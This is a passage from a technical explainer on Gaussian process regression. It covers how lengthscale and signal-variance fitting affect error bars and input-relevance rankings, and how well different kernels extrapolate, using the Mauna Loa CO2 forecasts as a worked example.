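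This example also shows that a long lengthscale doesn't always come with narrow error bars. With one lengthscale for all three inputs, Patel's fit gave ℓ = 27 and σ_f² = 111, although the output's variance is only about 1. The typical slope σ_f/ℓ is then 0.39, so the prior allows substantial change along each input. The risk of overly narrow error bars is greatest when σ_f is small compared with the lengthscale, for example when σ_f reflects the effects of other inputs and the input in question had little effect within its observed range.

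Lengthscales are also an unstable measure. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), a survey of automatic relevance determination, explains a result that Zhang proved in 2004 for Matérn kernels. Even if observations fill a fixed region ever more densely, they determine only certain combinations of the signal variance and the lengthscale. For the kernel of order 1/2 with one input, the combination is σ_f²/ℓ. A model with σ_f² = 1 and ℓ = 1 and another with σ_f² = 4 and ℓ = 4 therefore behave almost identically among the data. Far from the data, the standard deviation levels off at 1 in the first model and at 2 in the second.

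### Better measures of relevance

Piironen and Vehtari's alternative starts from the full model with all inputs and looks for a smaller model that reproduces its predictions. For a given subset of inputs, a step they call projection chooses the smaller model's hyperparameters to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the two models' distributions of function values at the training points. An extra noise term absorbs the variation that the omitted inputs had explained. To rank the inputs, the method starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that brings the smaller model closest to the full one.

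In the eight-input test, removing any one input caused the same projection error on average, so the method correctly rated them as equally important. The two methods were also compared on three public datasets, covering house prices in Boston (13 inputs), car prices (38) and crime rates (102), each split at random into training and test records 50 times. On all three, the projection method needed fewer inputs than the lengthscale ranking to get close to the full model's accuracy, most clearly for cars and crime. The projection search took about 40 minutes for the Boston data, 4 hours for cars and 15 hours for crime, while the lengthscale ranking needs no extra computation once the full model is fitted.

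Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, proposed two cheaper methods that examine the fitted model's predictions:

- The KL method moves one input of a training point by a tiny amount, 0.0001 of a standard deviation, and measures how much the predictive distribution changes. With normal noise this is roughly the slope of the predictive mean divided by the predictive standard deviation. The method averages the result over all training points.
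- The VAR method lets one input vary over the values that are plausible given the point's other inputs, and computes the variance of the predictive mean. To decide what is plausible, it fits a joint normal distribution to the training inputs.

When the eight-input test was repeated with uniform inputs, both new methods still rated the wavy inputs higher, but by much less than the lengthscales did. When the inputs were normal with a standard deviation of 0.4, both methods rated all eight almost equally. The results differ because the KL method responds to steepness. On average, the waviest curve is about 1.6 times as steep as the straightest with uniform inputs, but only about 1.2 times as steep with normal inputs. Adding 42 useless inputs did not change the pattern.

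Paananen and colleagues tested the methods on the three datasets above and two more, one on concrete strength (7 inputs) and one on diabetes (8 inputs). They refitted the model with only the top-ranked inputs, over 50 random splits. Both methods selected better inputs than ranking by lengthscale did on all five datasets, with the largest gains in the first few inputs. Their selections also varied less between splits. On the Boston data, both usually put the same input first, while ranking by lengthscale put each of three other inputs first about equally often.

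### Do these methods help outside the data?

None of these methods tests what happens beyond the training range. Projection compares the two models only at the training inputs, and Piironen and Vehtari point out that matching a finite set of points is easy, but ensuring that the match extends to new locations is hard. The KL method moves each training point only a negligible distance. The VAR method covers a wider range, but only values typical of the training data. An input that was constant in training has no spread, so its VAR score is zero. Two inputs that always moved together both score close to zero, even if one of them drives the output, because knowing one fixes the other.

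Using these rankings to drop inputs can even make extrapolation worse. Apart from the constant noise term, the smaller model's error bars include no uncertainty about the effect of changing an omitted input. If input 2 from the opening example ranks last and the user drops it, the model makes exactly the same prediction at input 2 = 20 as at input 2 = 0.

*Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences* (Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari, 2019) developed the KL method further and tested it on models that are wrong near the edges of the data. The models were given error bars that widen away from the centre. Dividing the slope by the uncertainty then gave a better ranking than the slope alone for four of the six types of function. The paper cautions that the results may mislead if the model's uncertainty is poor. For an input with a very long lengthscale, the error bars hardly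 widen at the edges, so the correction does little where it would be most useful.

### What automatic relevance determination is good for

Piironen and Vehtari use separate lengthscales in their own models, as do Paananen and colleagues. Both groups stress that they object only to interpreting the lengthscales as measures of relevance. The extra flexibility often improves the fit.

Cai argues that ranking inputs by lengthscale is practical because it needs no separate algorithm and most software offers it as a single option. With 120 observations of a function that used only one of its two inputs, the fitted lengthscale was 1.7 for that input and about 140 for the other. Cai recommends the method for up to a few thousand observations and about twenty inputs. Beyond that, weak effects become hard to see. In a test with 150 observations and 40 inputs, three of them relevant, the two strongest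 still stood out, but the weakest was almost indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones. Cai also notes that no theorem guarantees that the ranking finds the right inputs.

The ranking is useful for screening only if the user has standardised the inputs and validated the fit. Adding an artificial input that is known to be irrelevant also helps. Its fitted lengthscale is roughly what to expect from an irrelevant input in that dataset, and so gives a better cut-off than an arbitrary number. If the prior mean contains a linear trend, as mogp-emulator notes, the lengthscales reflect only curved effects and interactions, so an input with a purely linear effect will look irrelevant.

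The manual defines an inactive input as one that changes the output only slightly when it varies over the range for which the user wants predictions, so screening runs have to cover that whole range. If they had covered input 2 from 0 to 20 in the opening example, the slope of 0.1 would have changed the output by 2, twice the signal standard deviation, and the data would not have looked flat.

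## Can the error bars be trusted when the lengthscales were fitted to the same data?

Most users fit the lengthscales, signal variance and noise variance to their data, then make predictions as if the fitted values were exact. Statisticians call this the plug-in approach, or empirical Bayes. The resulting error bars include uncertainty about the function given those hyperparameters, but not uncertainty about the hyperparameters themselves.

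The diagonal example shows how much this can matter. Two models with exactly the same likelihood predicted 1 and 9 at the point (1, 9), each with a standard deviation of 0. A plug-in user gets one of these answers and no warning. If the user gives each model a probability of one half, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 4. In general, when the hyperparameters are uncertain,

total variance = average of the predictive variances + variance of the predictive means.

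The plug-in approach reports one of the variances in the first term and drops the second term.

Choosing the wrong kernel is a separate problem, and more data may not help with it at all. If the function does come from a squared-exponential process, uncertainty about the hyperparameters shrinks as data accumulate. *Sharp Asymptotic Theory of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives convergence rates for the fitted signal variance, lengthscale and noise variance in this case, and shows that their errors become jointly normal. The convergence can be slow, however. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, cite a result by Qaqish and Li for noisy data with one input, in which the error in the lengthscale shrinks like (log n/log log n)^(−3/2). This rate falls by less than half between a thousand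 points and a million.

### What a lengthscale that is too long does

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, drew one function from a squared-exponential process with a lengthscale of 1 and a signal variance of 1.5. They measured it at random inputs between −10 and 10, with a noise variance of 0.1, and modelled it with a lengthscale of 3 and a signal variance of 1. They plotted the 95% band as the sample grew from 3 to 40 observations. The band was narrow and in the wrong place after three observations, and it did not recover with more data.

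This happens because the function's slope has a standard deviation of 1.22 under the true process but only 0.33 under the model. The model therefore rules out most of the function's actual bends and treats observations that reveal them as noise.

Neiswanger and Ramdas fixed the lengthscale at 3 instead of fitting it, so their simulation shows the effect of a wrong value, not how often fitting produces one. With 40 points spread over the range, fitting would probably have moved the lengthscale towards 1. They think tuning the hyperparameters helps, but probably only if the kernel suits the function and the function is equally smooth everywhere. When they searched for a function's minimum using a mismatched prior, the standard method was overconfident about its progress and failed to find the minimum.

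### When more data makes the coverage worse

Coverage is the proportion of repeated experiments in which the band contains the truth, so a trustworthy 95% band should have coverage of about 95%. Hadji and Szabó (2021) prove in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors* that fitting the scale of a squared-exponential kernel can drive the coverage to zero.

The setting is an idealised version of regression called the Gaussian white noise model. The unknown function is a sum of waves of rising frequency, and the user observes the coefficient f_i of each wave with noise variance 1/n, so n acts as the sample size. The prior gives the i-th coefficient a variance of exp(−i/a)/a, which makes it closely resemble a prior with a squared-exponential kernel. The hyperparameter a behaves like an inverse lengthscale because a larger a allows more high-frequency variation.

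The true functions in the theorem are rougher than typical draws from the prior. Their squared coefficients decay like i^(−1−2β), where β measures smoothness. Hadji and Szabó fit the parameter a by maximum marginal likelihood and build a ball around the predictive mean that holds 95% of the posterior probability. The coverage of this ball tends to zero for every function in the class.

The model almost ignores coefficients whose prior variance is well below 1/n, treating their observed values as noise. These are the coefficients beyond a cutoff at about I = a log(n/a). Each coefficient below the cutoff adds about 1/n to the posterior variance, so the squared radius of the ball is about I/n. The coefficients beyond the cutoff are nearly zero in the prediction but not in the true function, and the squares of their true values add up to about I^(−2β). The fit puts the cutoff no higher than about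 (n/log n)^(1/(1+2β)). At that value, the squared error from the ignored coefficients is about log n times the squared radius, so the error is about √log n times the radius.

That factor grows slowly, from 2.6 at n = 1,000 to 3.7 at n = 1,000,000. Because it keeps growing, multiplying the radius by any constant only postpones the failure to a larger n.

If the true coefficients fall exponentially, as the prior assumes, a ball enlarged by a constant does reach full coverage. The failure therefore comes from using a very smooth kernel for a function of ordinary roughness. Fitting the scale by likelihood doesn't remove the mismatch, because the resulting function is still too smooth.

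Hadji and Szabó propose two repairs. The first multiplies the ball's radius by a power of log n. They prove that this is enough for coverage over a broad class of functions, but it makes the bands very wide. The second multiplies the fitted a by log n, which shortens the lengthscale, and enlarges the ball by a constant. This restores coverage for the functions on which the ordinary method fails.

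They also ran ordinary regressions, with inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1 and a noise variance of 0.5. The true function had coefficients i^(−3/2) cos(i), which give it a sharp peak near x = 0.32. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows how often the pointwise 95% interval contained the true value with 1,000 observations.

| Method | x = 0.25 | At the peak | x = 0.75 | Average width |
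|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, fitted scale | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Same, interval multiplied by log n | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Same, fitted scale multiplied by log n | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |
| Matérn, fitted order | 100% | 51% | 100% | 0.34 |

At x = 0.25, the ordinary method's coverage fell from 84% with 100 observations to 69% with 500 and 57% with 1,000, because the intervals narrowed faster than the error shrank. The scale correction and the Matérn kernel both restored coverage at x = 0.25, but at the peak they reached only half. The theorem is about the whole function, so these results at single points support it but don't test it directly.

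All of these predictions lie within the sampled range. Outside it, a lengthscale that is too long does more damage.

### How much does fitting the signal variance help?

The signal variance scales the error bars directly, and unlike the lengthscale it has a simple formula when the data contain no noise. If R is the matrix of correlations between the training inputs, the fitted value is

σ_f² = (y − m)ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − m)/n.

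With a single observation and a prior mean of 0, the fitted σ_f is |y|. An observation of 20 then gives error bars ten times as wide as an observation of 2, so surprising data widen the error bars when the user fits σ_f.

Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, analysed how well fitting the signal variance protects against overconfidence. They studied Matérn-type kernels with a fixed lengthscale, noise-free data spread evenly over the domain, and a true function that may be much rougher than the kernel assumes. They measured overconfidence by the error divided by the predictive standard deviation. When the signal variance is fitted to n data points, this ratio grows at most like √n, apart from logarithmic factors, and they call this "slow" overconfidence.

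With a fixed signal variance, the ratio can grow much faster. Suppose a user models a function of one input that has kinks, using a Matérn kernel of order 5/2. On the scale used in the theorem, the kernel has smoothness 3 and the function 3/2, so the ratio can grow like n^(3/2). Quadrupling the data could then multiply the ratio by eight, compared with roughly two when the signal variance is fitted. The experiments by Karvonen and colleagues suggest that even the √n bound is pessimistic.

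They prove the √n bound for functions in the kernel's function space. It holds for every kernel, including the squared-exponential, and at every point, including points outside the data. The guarantee is still weak for extrapolation, for two reasons. The squared-exponential kernel's space excludes even straight lines. The bound also includes the ratio of the true function's size to the predictive mean's size, which can be enormous if the function varies little where the user sampled it.

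In the heating example, all ten measurements equal the prior mean of 0, so the formula gives σ_f = 0 and error bars of zero width everywhere, even though the function rises below x = 0.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is an alternative that chooses hyperparameters by how well the model predicts each observation from the others. *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2023) compares it with maximum likelihood for estimating the scale of a much rougher kernel, that of Brownian motion, from noise-free data. In this setting, in the limit of many observations, cross-validation gives well-calibrated error bars for a broader class of functions than maximum likelihood does.

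### Data that send the lengthscale to infinity

Fitting the lengthscale is harder to analyse than fitting the signal variance, and it can go wrong when there is very little data. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, show that when the data are noise-free, a small change in the data can cause a large change in the fitted lengthscale.

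Their central result concerns data that differ from the prior mean by the same constant at every input, for example measurements that all equal 5 when the prior mean is 0. With two or more such observations, the likelihood rises without limit as the lengthscale grows, so the fitted lengthscale is infinite and the model predicts the same constant everywhere with zero variance. They prove this for Matérn-type kernels with any number of inputs and for the squared-exponential kernel with one input.

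Two observations one unit apart make the mechanism visible. Suppose the prior mean is 0, σ_f is fixed at 1, the first output is 1 and the second is larger by a small amount δ. If ρ is the correlation between the two function values, the log likelihood is, apart from terms that hardly change when ρ is near 1,

−½ log(1 − ρ) − δ²/(4(1 − ρ)).

The first term favors a correlation close to 1, and only the second keeps the fit from reaching 1. The best fit is at 1 − ρ = δ²/2, which for the squared-exponential kernel means a lengthscale of about 1/δ. This makes the typical slope σ_f/ℓ equal to the one slope in the data. When δ is exactly 0, the fitted lengthscale grows without limit.

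| Difference between the outputs | Fitted lengthscale | Prediction 20 units past the data | Standard deviation there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | Infinite | 1 | 0 |

Changing the second output from 1.1 to 1.01 makes the error bar far from the data more than 30 times smaller. Few people would think two nearly equal measurements justify such certainty 20 units away.

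Constant data can occur in practice. Two simulators of the same phenomenon may differ by a constant, so a user who models the difference between them will meet this problem. The first measurements in a search for a function's maximum may also fall in a region where the function is flat.

Several obvious remedies fail. For Matérn-type kernels, Karvonen and Oates prove that the lengthscale is still infinite if the user fits it by leave-one-out cross-validation, estimates the prior mean from the data, or fits the signal variance at the same time.

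Assuming some noise restores well-posedness in the formal sense, provided the fitted lengthscale changes continuously with the data. The variance can no longer reach zero, but with σ_f = 1 and a very long lengthscale, it approaches σ_n²/(n + σ_n²) at every input, which is tiny when the noise term σ_n² is tiny. In the heating example, with GPyTorch's default noise term of 10⁻⁶ and the lengthscale fixed at 2, the error at x = −2 was only three or four standard deviations. If the lengthscale is fitted as well, maximizing the likelihood drives it towards infinity. The standard deviation then approaches 0.0003, and the error of 2 is more than 6,000 standard deviations.

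A prior on the lengthscale also works if its density falls off fast enough. Karvonen and Oates have reservations about this approach because the choice of prior then determines the answer, which makes the approach awkward to automate. They recommend that software check for constant data and warn the user.

The fitted lengthscale can also grow without limit as observations accumulate, even when the data are not constant. Pramanick and Karvonen study noise-free measurements of a fixed function of one input. If the function is bandlimited, meaning that it contains no frequencies above some maximum, the fitted lengthscale grows at least in proportion to √log n. The same holds when cross-validation chooses the lengthscale. This minimum rate is slow, since √log n only doubles as n goes from 10 to 10,000.

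The result holds wherever the inputs lie in the interval, even if they are all in a small part of it. The likelihood depends only on the measured values, so if a function matches a bandlimited one in the sampled region but differs outside it, the fitted lengthscale grows in the same way, and the error bars outside that region are too narrow.

### Overfitting with many lengthscales

The marginal likelihood averages over functions but not over hyperparameters, which the user sets to the values that maximise it. With 20 or 100 lengthscales, there are many ways to raise the marginal likelihood by chance.

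*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) gives an extreme example of this. The data were 100 evenly spaced points from a squared-exponential process with a lengthscale of 0.75, and the models trained on the first 50. A standard model with a constant mean did not extrapolate especially well to the other 50, but its predictions were reasonable and its uncertainty looked well calibrated. A second model replaced the constant with a small neural network and fitted the network's roughly 2,700 parameters by maximising the same likelihood. Its extrapolations were wrong and very confident. Fitting separate lengthscales works in the same way, but the effect should be weaker because they are far less flexible than a neural network.

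Mohammed and Cawley (2017) looked for this overfitting in Gaussian process regression on public datasets with many inputs. The squared-exponential kernel with one lengthscale per input had the best marginal likelihood of the kernels they compared, but not the lowest test error. Cawley and Talbot had found a similar problem in 2007 with kernel classifiers tuned by cross-validation. They improved results on a suite of thirteen benchmarks by adding a penalty on the hyperparameters, which is equivalent to a prior.

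For extrapolation, the main concern is whether the fitted lengthscales are too long. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, where the true lengthscales were known, the result depended on the optimiser. A quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of curvature to take larger steps, pushed the average fitted lengthscale well above the true value, while plain gradient descent stayed near the peak of the prior. The average is a crude summary because a few very long lengthscales can raise it a great deal, but even one is enough to narrow the error bars along that input.

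Cai suggests an easy check, which is to run the fit from several random starting points and compare the final marginal likelihoods. A wide spread is a sign of many local optima. A narrow spread is only limited reassurance, because the runs may have reached different lengthscales that the data cannot distinguish, and these also have nearly equal likelihoods.

### Averaging over the hyperparameters

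The main response to these problems is to average the predictive distribution over many sets of hyperparameters instead of choosing one. The user puts a prior on the hyperparameters and weights each set by its posterior density, which is proportional to its prior density times its marginal likelihood. The variance of the averaged distribution includes both terms of the formula at the start of this section. Researchers call this method fully Bayesian or hierarchical Gaussian process regression.

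The average has no closed formula, so a program usually draws a few hundred or a few thousand sets of hyperparameters from the posterior with a Monte Carlo sampler and averages their predictions. *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) considers this approach and a faster one that approximates the posterior with a fitted normal distribution.

Sampling the hyperparameters takes more computing time than fitting a single set, because each new set requires building and inverting a new covariance matrix. If an ordinary fit takes 50 gradient steps and a sampler takes 1,000 draws with 10 gradient steps each, the sampler does 200 times as much work. It also has to store or rebuild 1,000 matrices to make predictions.

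Averaging over hyperparameters has the clearest measured gains in models with many of them. *Fully Bayesian inference for latent variable Gaussian process models* (2022) studies models with categorical inputs, such as the type of material. The model gives each category a position on a numerical scale and treats the positions as extra hyperparameters. On engineering models and materials datasets, averaging gave substantially better uncertainty estimates than using point estimates in every example. It often improved predictive accuracy substantially too, and never made it significantly worse. The paper recommends averaging most strongly for categorical inputs with many levels, which have the most positions to estimate.

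But averaging over lengthscales can't repair a kernel that is too smooth. Hadji and Szabó's theorem also covers the hierarchical method with the usual priors on the scale, such as gamma and inverse gamma, and the coverage still tends to zero for the same functions. The kernel describes these functions poorly at every lengthscale, so all the models being averaged have the same fault.

Averaging over lengthscales also can't supply information that the data lack. If a chemist has measured a reaction only at 1 bar, the posterior for the pressure lengthscale is exactly the prior. Suppose the chemist considers just two values, 0.69 and 10 bar. The predicted yield at 2 bar then depends on the prior probability of the 10 bar lengthscale.

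| Prior probability of the lengthscale of 10 | Mean at 2 bar | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 1.86 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1.99 | 0.10 |

Averaging is still an improvement. With a 90% prior probability on the long lengthscale, it gives a standard deviation five times that of the long lengthscale alone. The resulting distribution is not normal. Most of it is a narrow spike near 2 and the rest is spread widely around 0.71, so the mean plus or minus two standard deviations summarizes it poorly. A user who wants to predict at 2 bar should choose the prior on the pressure lengthscale with that prediction in mind, because further measurements at 1 bar will never change the probabilities it assigns.

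## Which kernels and mean functions extrapolate better, and at what price?

Far from the data, a Gaussian process's predictions reflect the prior mean and kernel the user chose. Changing either can improve extrapolation, but only by assuming something about the function where there are no measurements.

### Matérn and rational quadratic kernels

The smallest change is to replace the squared-exponential kernel with a Matérn kernel. Karvonen and Oates consider order 3/2 or 5/2 a reasonable default for a user without real prior information. This improves the error bars just outside the data. With order 3/2, one input and σ_f = 1, the standard deviation one lengthscale past the last measurement is at least 0.82, no matter how many noise-free measurements come before it. With the squared-exponential kernel, it can shrink to zero.

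The mean does not improve. The earlier example has two exact observations, f(0) = 0 and f(0.5) = 0.5, and a lengthscale of 1.

| x | Squared-exponential | Matérn, order 3/2 | Straight line through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.26 ± 0.04 | 0.26 ± 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.72 ± 0.66 | 0.36 ± 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.01 ± 1.00 | 4 |

Here and below, ± gives one standard deviation. The Matérn model stops following the trend sooner, and by x = 4 the two models are equally wrong. Between the observations, the Matérn error bar is four times as wide, as the first row shows. If the function is very smooth, the Matérn model needs more data to reach the same precision.

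A rational quadratic kernel keeps some influence at much longer distances. Its formula is

k = σ_f² (1 + r²/2α)^(−α),

where r is the distance in lengthscales and α is a positive number. Rasmussen (2006), in *Advances in Gaussian Processes*, a conference tutorial, derives it by averaging squared-exponential kernels over a range of lengthscales. A small α gives a wide range, and as α grows the kernel turns back into the squared-exponential. The averaging answers a practical complaint of Duvenaud's, that the smallest wiggle in a function usually sets the fitted lengthscale, so a small rough patch can ruin extrapolation in the smooth parts.

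The table shows the weight that a single noise-free observation keeps in the prediction. The prior mean gets the rest.

| Distance in lengthscales | Squared-exponential | Matérn, order 3/2 | Rational quadratic, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 10 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0000006 | 0.02 |

With a rational quadratic kernel, the mean returns to the prior mean more gradually than with a squared-exponential kernel, but it still returns, and the variance still levels off at σ_f². Like the squared exponential, the rational quadratic kernel is analytic. For α = 1 and one input, its spectral density falls exponentially with frequency, so a small cluster of precise data can still determine the function everywhere, and the error bars remain too narrow.

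For users who are sure that their function has infinitely many derivatives, Karvonen and Oates suggest kernels that are only just analytic, or infinitely differentiable kernels that are not analytic, which they call Gevrey kernels. Few Gevrey kernels have a closed formula, and with more than one input, the only ones that do are products of one-input kernels.

### A straight line in the model

To continue a trend, the model has to contain one. Suppose the function includes a line ax + b, where a and b have independent normal priors with mean zero and variances A and B. The covariance between the line's values at x and x' is then

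k(x, x') = A x x' + B,

so adding this kernel to another one adds an unknown line to the model. The user can instead write the line into the prior mean and estimate a and b. With very large A and B, the two routes give the same predictions.

Unlike the kernels above, this one depends on where the inputs are, not just how far apart they are, and its variance grows with x².

In the earlier example, the squared-exponential model was given eleven exact measurements of f(x) = x at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and it predicted 5 ± 3 at every distant point. If we switch to a Matérn kernel of order 1/2 with the same settings (σ_f = 3, ℓ = 3) and add a line with no prior restriction on its slope or height, the model predicts 30 ± 10.8 at x = 30 and 100 ± 39 at x = 100. The mean now continues the trend, and the error bar grows with distance because the slope was estimated from only ten units of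 data.

If the true function levels off at 10 just after the last measurement, these predictions are wrong by 1.9 and 2.3 standard deviations. The squared-exponential model did much worse on a function that kept rising, with errors of 8 and 32 standard deviations. The error bars are wide because the rough Matérn term could have produced much of the observed slope by chance. A smoother kernel, or a line with only independent noise around it, would leave less doubt about the slope.

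### Random walks

With a random-walk kernel, predictions beyond the data do not return to a fixed level. The simplest example is Brownian motion, whose changes over separate intervals are independent. Its covariance is σ_B² min(x, x'), with inputs measured from a starting point. For any x beyond the last training input, min(x, x_i) = x_i, so the covariances with the data no longer change with x. The predictive mean therefore stays at its value at the last input. With noise-free data, the variance at a distance h beyond that input is σ_B²h, which grows without limit.

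Integrating a random walk gives a smoother process. Integrated Brownian motion continues the last slope in a straight line, and if the data fix the height and slope at the edge, its variance at a distance h past the edge grows like h³/3. Integrating once more also continues the curvature, so the extrapolation is a parabola and the variance grows like h⁵/20.

On the straight-line data, the step from each measurement to the next is 1, so the fitted σ_B is 1.

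| Model | Prediction at x = 30 | Prediction at x = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 5 ± 3 | 5 ± 3 |
| Matérn of order 1/2 plus a free line | 30 ± 10.8 | 100 ± 39 |
| Brownian motion | 10 ± 4.5 | 10 ± 9.5 |
| Integrated Brownian motion | 30 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |

The variance can grow and still be too small. If the function keeps rising, the error of the Brownian forecast grows in proportion to h, but the forecast's standard deviation grows only like √h. At x = 100 the truth is 9.5 standard deviations from the forecast. The model in the last row has the opposite problem, because it treats the line as certain to continue forever. The slope never changes in the data, so the fit sets the magnitude of the slope's random changes to zero.

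### Periodic, summed and multiplied kernels

A periodic kernel makes the function repeat exactly:

k = σ_f² exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x')/p)/ℓ²),

where p is the period. An observation is as informative a thousand periods away as it is at its own input. The mean never returns to the prior mean, and the error bars never widen, which is right for a clock and risky for almost anything else. If the model's period is wrong by 1%, then after 50 cycles its forecast is half a cycle out. It predicts troughs where the peaks are, with the same narrow error bars as in the first cycle.

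Multiplying the periodic kernel by a squared-exponential one lets the pattern drift. The squared-exponential kernel's lengthscale sets how long the pattern lasts, and at distances from the data much longer than this lengthscale, the seasonal forecast fades to zero.

Duvenaud describes multiplying kernels as roughly an AND operation and adding them as roughly an OR. A product of two kernels is high only when both are high, so the factor that decays fastest limits how far the model can extrapolate. A sum is high when either kernel is high, so each part of the function extrapolates according to its own kernel, and a trend can continue long after a short-lived fluctuation has died out.

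With several inputs, the squared-exponential kernel is a product over the inputs, so a training point has much effect on the prediction at a new point only if the two are close in every input. An additive kernel, k₁(x₁, x₁') + k₂(x₂, x₂'), models the function as f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), so it can extrapolate to combinations of input values that are absent from the data. In the diagonal example, with training points from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and output t at (t, t), the ordinary model with lengthscales of 2 predicts 0.09 ± 6.0 at (1, 9). An additive model with the same total variance attributes half the trend to each input, so it predicts 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, with a standard deviation of 4.2.

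That was the best compromise between the two extreme explanations of the data, 1 and 9, and the error bar includes both. The additive model assumes that the inputs do not interact, so it cannot represent an effect of pressure that occurs only at high temperature.

### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

The best-known demonstration of a composite kernel is also a forecast, and enough time has passed to check it. The Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii has measured atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1958. Rasmussen and Williams modelled the monthly averages up to the end of 2003 in their 2006 textbook with a sum of four kernels:

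- a squared-exponential trend with a standard deviation of 66 parts per million (ppm) and a lengthscale of 67 years;
- a seasonal cycle of 2.4 ppm, periodic but drifting over about 90 years;
- medium-term irregularities of 0.66 ppm, with a rational quadratic kernel (lengthscale 1.2 years, α = 0.78);
- noise, partly independent from month to month and partly correlated over 1.6 months.

The model has eleven hyperparameters, including the smoothness of the seasonal cycle, and maximum marginal likelihood is used to fit them all. Before fitting, the user subtracts the average concentration, which then serves as the prior mean.

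The published forecast is a plotted curve, but a rough calculation gives approximate values. The calculation uses the textbook's trend and medium-term terms, a prior mean of 342 ppm, and annual averages for 1959 to 2003 from NOAA (2024). It gives about 391 ± 2 ppm for 2013 and 404 ± 4 ppm for 2023. The measured averages were 396.7 and 421.1 ppm, so the forecast was too low by about three standard deviations after ten years and four after twenty.

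Twenty years is only 0.3 lengthscales, well within the distance over which Duvenaud's rule of thumb allows extrapolation, but the rule covers only the shape of the mean, not the error bars. Extrapolated further, the model's mean would peak in the middle of this century at around 425 ppm, a level the atmosphere has already reached, and then fall back towards 342 ppm.

Engels and Fonnesbeck (2022) repeated the exercise with the same structure and found the same bias. In *Gaussian Process for CO2 at Mauna Loa*, a worked example for the PyMC software library, they trained on data to the end of 2003 and predicted when the concentration would first reach 400 ppm. It did so in May 2013, but the upper edge of their band, two standard deviations above the mean, did not reach 400 until May 2015, so the 2013 measurement lay above the band. They put priors on the hyperparameters and used a single best-fitting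 set of values, with a trend lengthscale of about 50 years.

They offer three explanations. Their prior mean of zero, which in their units is the first measurement (about 316 ppm), pulled the forecast down. The concentration may be rising faster than linearly. Using a single set of hyperparameters also understates the uncertainty by an unknown amount. They suggest using the pre-industrial concentration as the prior mean and adding data on fossil-fuel emissions.

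*Mauna Loa time series*, an example in Julia, also trained on data before 2004. Its forecast captured the trend and the seasons but gradually fell below the measurements up to 2015. In *Gaussian processes (2/3)*, Roelants trained on data before 2010. The predictions drifted from the record as they moved further from the training data, and the uncertainty interval widened.

The fitted trend also varies between versions of the model. scikit-learn's *Forecasting of CO2 level on Mona Loa dataset using Gaussian process regression* uses data to 2001 and fits a trend with a standard deviation of 44.8 ppm and a lengthscale of 51.6 years. An older edition, *Gaussian process regression (GPR) on Mauna Loa CO2 data*, gives 34.4 ppm and 41.8 years, and calls the model's predictions "very confident" until around 2015. A university exercise written with scikit-learn fits a plain squared-exponential kernel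 plus noise without subtracting the average. The trend must then account for the whole CO2 level from a prior mean of 0 ppm, and its standard deviation rises to 316 ppm, the software's upper limit. All of these models describe the observed decades well, but their standard deviations in the far future range from 34 to 316 ppm.

### Would a polynomial trend have done better?

Least-squares polynomials fitted to the same 45 annual averages give these forecasts:

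| Trend fitted to 1959–2003 | 2013 (ppm) | 2023 (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 386 | 400 |
| Quadratic | 396 | 418 |
| Cubic | 390 | 402 |
| Quartic | 398 | 434 |
| Squared-exponential trend (approximate) | 391 | 404 |
| Measured | 397 | 421 |

The quadratic does very well, but the straight line does worse than the squared-exponential trend it was supposed to improve on. A user in 2003 had no sure way to pick the quadratic. The cubic and quartic fit the data slightly better because they have more terms, and their forecasts for 2023 differ by 32 ppm.

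A term in the prior mean that extrapolates well in one direction can be badly wrong in the other. Extended backwards, the successful quadratic reaches a minimum of 298 ppm around 1921, then rises at earlier dates to 633 ppm in 1750, when the true figure was about 280. The squared-exponential model gives roughly 342 ± 66 ppm for 1750, which is a poor estimate, but its error bar is wide enough to include the true value.

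### Rasmussen's random-walk model

*Mauna Loa Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Model* (Rasmussen, 2024) replaces the squared-exponential trend with a sum of three random walks, Brownian motion and its first and second integrals, which all start from zero in 1750. It also changes the prior mean to 280 ppm, the pre-industrial concentration, so the model gives the right value for 1750 by construction. Squared-exponential kernels remain only for the slow change of the seasonal cycle (over 141 years) and a small noise term correlated over about five weeks.

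The drifting seasonal term is useful here because the yearly cycle changed in ways that an exactly periodic kernel would have missed. Rasmussen (2025) reports in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Growth Rate* that the gap between the yearly peak and trough grew from 5.8 ppm in 1960 to 7.0 ppm in 2022, and that the cycle moved earlier in the year.

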